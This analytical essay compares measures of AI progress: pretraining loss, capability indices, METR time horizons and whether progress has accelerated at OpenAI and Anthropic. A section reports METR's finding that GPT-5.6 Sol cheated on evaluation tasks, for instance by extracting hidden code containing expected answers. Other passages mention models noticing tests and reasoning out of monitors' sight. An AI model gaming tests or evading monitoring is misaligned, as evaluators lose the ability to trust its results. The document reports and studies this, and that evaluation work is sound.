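Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit mainly because it ignores reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for successful answers. 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of his post, gives the figures for OpenAI's models. The index is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

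| | Release | Loss | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower index score, so the two measures rank the models differently. No monotone transformation of either measure can remove this disagreement. Sampling error is unlikely to explain it, because in Epoch AI's public version of the index the 95% interval is 131 to 139 for GPT-4.5 and 144 to 149 for o3. A rule blocking models with a loss below 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3.

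Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all have the same loss on Anthropic's own measure, 0.279, but their index scores rise from 130 to 132.9 to 140.5.

Pachocki had already conceded that loss misses such gains, so the two companies agree on the facts but disagree about what a limit should restrain. By his account, reinforcement learning drew o3's abilities out of a base model that predicted text about as well as GPT-4. Loss would then indicate how much ability there is to draw out, while the index measures how much developers have drawn out so far. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. The table supports Kaplan's view. From GPT-4o to o3, the index rose by 22 points in 11 months with almost no change in loss, and nobody could have predicted the size of that gain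 from the loss.

Kaplan's next objection is that a limit would give developers a reason to make their loss look worse, which is easy to do. The Chinese news site ifeng lists some of his examples, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding other training objectives. Neither change has to weaken the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. A company that wanted to lower its index score, however, would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

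Index scores still depend on how the models are tested. In Kaplan's comparison, Claude models ran in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public one, so the 3-point lead of Claude Fable 5.2 (179.4) over GPT-6.2 Astra (176.4) was not measured under equivalent conditions. Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 in November.

Kaplan also warns that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. In automated tests of four Claude models that went through later training together, the misalignment score fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest (lower is better). He calls this evidence preliminary, partly because the largest model was the most likely to notice that it was being tested. However, OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without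 writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

The two proposals are closer than this dispute suggests, because both combine loss with other measures. Pachocki wants limits based on "perplexity and other measurements". Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the index, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI speeds up AI research.

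### Comparing losses between companies

Anthropic's loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Each company uses its own data and units, so the gap between these figures and OpenAI's 0.761 does not mean that Anthropic's models predict text better. Faisal notes that only the shapes of the two curves can be compared.

Two models' losses are directly comparable only if they are measured on the same text with the same tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's evaluation set and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft also used OpenAI's tokeniser, so the two losses are comparable.

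Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggests that companies with different tokenisers use bits per byte, which divides the total loss on a text by its length in bytes instead of tokens. For example, two models might give a 1,000-byte file the same probability, with a total loss of 200 nats. If one tokeniser splits the file into 250 tokens and the other into 200, the losses per token are 0.8 and 1.0, but both models score 0.29 bits per byte.

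Tokenisers may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own series. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published curve is not corrected for a change of tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokeniser that produces fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token, so an uncorrected change could hide some progress between the two models. That change could not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless the tokeniser changed again.

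The philosopher Toby Ord worries more broadly that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluation set is small. The set also contains only OpenAI's code, and newer models may predict it better partly because their training data includes more code of that kind. Microsoft's result shows that another company's model can reach a low loss on the same code, but one model cannot confirm the shape of a four-year curve. Publishing losses on several kinds of text would be a better test.

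### How time horizons work

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret than loss because its unit is human working time. IEEE Spectrum describes the procedure. Researchers time people on tasks of varying complexity and then have models attempt the same tasks. A logistic regression relates a model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time,

P(success) = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time that people need, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls with each doubling of task length. This resembles item response theory, except that an item's difficulty comes from timing people, not from the models' answers.

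The 50% horizon, h, doesn't determine how reliable a model is on shorter tasks. The log-odds of 80% are 1.39, so the 80% horizon is h × 2^(−1.39/β). Two models with the same 50% horizon of 8 hours therefore have different 80% horizons if their values of β differ.

| | β = 0.6 | β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 15-minute tasks | 95% | 99.8% |
| Success on 1-hour tasks | 86% | 97% |
| Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% | 50% |
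| Success on 64-hour tasks | 14% | 3% |
| 80% horizon | 1.6 hours | 3.6 hours |

If β is the same for every model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, and both double at the same pace. If β varies, the choice of success rate can change which model leads. A model with a β of 0.6 would need a 50% horizon of 18 hours to match another model's 80% horizon of 3.6 hours.

People who use models for work may care more about the 80% horizon, and data on real work shows less dramatic progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam examines OpenAI's figures for its internal research tasks. From June to October 2026, the 80% horizon on these tasks grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart had implied. Naam points out that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks that a machine can grade, while real work is messier. But Naam compares measurements on OpenAI's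 tasks with extrapolations from METR's, so the gap doesn't show that progress on METR's tasks slowed.

### One model with three time horizons

METR (2026) found that the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. It cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same scaffold.

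| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not reported |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest. At the doubling time of about seven months that METR originally reported, that difference equals more than two and a half years of progress.

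Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completed the work as instructed, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it honestly. Counting it as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied instead on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly ahead of its rivals.

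### When did progress speed up?

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to each of four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. A pair of straight lines, one for non-reasoning models and one for reasoning models, fit best on the capability index, the logarithm of METR's horizon and a mathematics index. Performance jumped once, when reasoning models arrived, and the line for reasoning models rose two to three times as fast as the other.

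Several other accelerating curves fitted these three measures nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. The fourth measure, based on the programming test WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives models five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. It also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models. The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where software can check answers, so their agreement is weak evidence of acceleration in other kinds of work.

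Other analyses estimate when the changes happened and how large they were. The table combines estimates from Epoch AI, METR's study of Anthropic, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which analyzes OpenAI's data for METR.

| Measure | Models | Start of the faster trend | Speed relative to the earlier trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Best of any company | April 2024 | 1.9 times |
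| METR time horizon | Best of any company | October 2024 | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's version of the index | Anthropic's, including unreleased ones | October 2025 | 1.9 times |
| Loss on OpenAI's code | OpenAI's | February 2026 | 7.1 times |

For OpenAI's models, progress slowed when measured by the index but sped up when measured by loss. The index rose about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o3 and about 17 points a year from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra. Over the same two periods, the yearly fall in loss grew about fortyfold, from 0.002 to 0.09.

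The steep fall in loss may not be a lasting trend. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. Pachocki also gives most of the credit to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation. From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra, loss fell by an average of 0.04 a year, less than twice the 0.022 a year that Cotra and Denain found before 2026. If 2026 was a year of catching up, that average is a better guide to the future than the recent 0.156 a year.

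How much Anthropic's progress appears to have accelerated depends partly on which models the chart includes. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026) gives METR's 95% interval for the new rate as 1.5 to 2.8 times the earlier one. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with no change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also fits well. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle the matter.

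Combining companies in one trend line can also mislead. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The trend line for the best model from any company followed OpenAI first and Anthropic later. On this reading, Anthropic's acceleration could come from the late arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, whereas METR attributes most of it to the use of AI in research.

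### Which of these claims depend on the scale

METR's time horizon is the clearest example of how the measurement scale affects a claim of acceleration. Under the simple assumption that a task succeeds only if every step does, halving the error rate per step doubles the number of steps a model can complete.

| Success per step | 99% | 99.5% | 99.75% | 99.875% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps completed with a 50% chance of success | 69 | 138 | 277 | 554 |
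| Doublings since the first model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If these models came out a year apart, progress would speed up when measured in steps, stay constant in doublings and slow down in success per step. Epoch AI measures the logarithm of the horizon, so an acceleration on that scale means the doubling time became shorter. A 40% faster rate of progress would cut a doubling time of seven months to five.

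The acceleration in the index reflects faster progress only if a point represents about the same amount of progress at every level. It would disappear if a point gained after April 2024 represented only about half as much progress as a point gained before. The benchmark scores cannot rule this out, because more than one link function fits them.

A change of scale could also cancel the acceleration in loss, but only by treating a fall of 0.156 in 2026 as equal to an earlier fall of 0.022. Assuming a floor of 0.6 increases the acceleration from sevenfold to elevenfold, because the earlier rate removes about 7% of the reducible loss per year at a loss of 0.9, while the recent rate removes 78% at a loss of 0.8. The change in OpenAI's loss is therefore hard to explain by the choice of scale, though the choice of text could still explain it.

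A company crosses each part of a scale only once, so any claim that its progress has sped up compares different parts of the scale. Comparing two companies over the same range avoids this problem. In Epoch AI's public scores, OpenAI's best model rose from 128.9 in August 2024 to 146.8 in April 2025, when o3 was released, which took eight months. Anthropic's rose from 130.0 in June 2024 to 146.4 in September 2025, which took 15 months. OpenAI covered all of Anthropic's range in about half the time, which holds under any monotone transformation of the index. However, the margins of error are several points wide, and Claude Opus 4 was within 4 points of o3 by May 2025, so the true difference in speed could be smaller.
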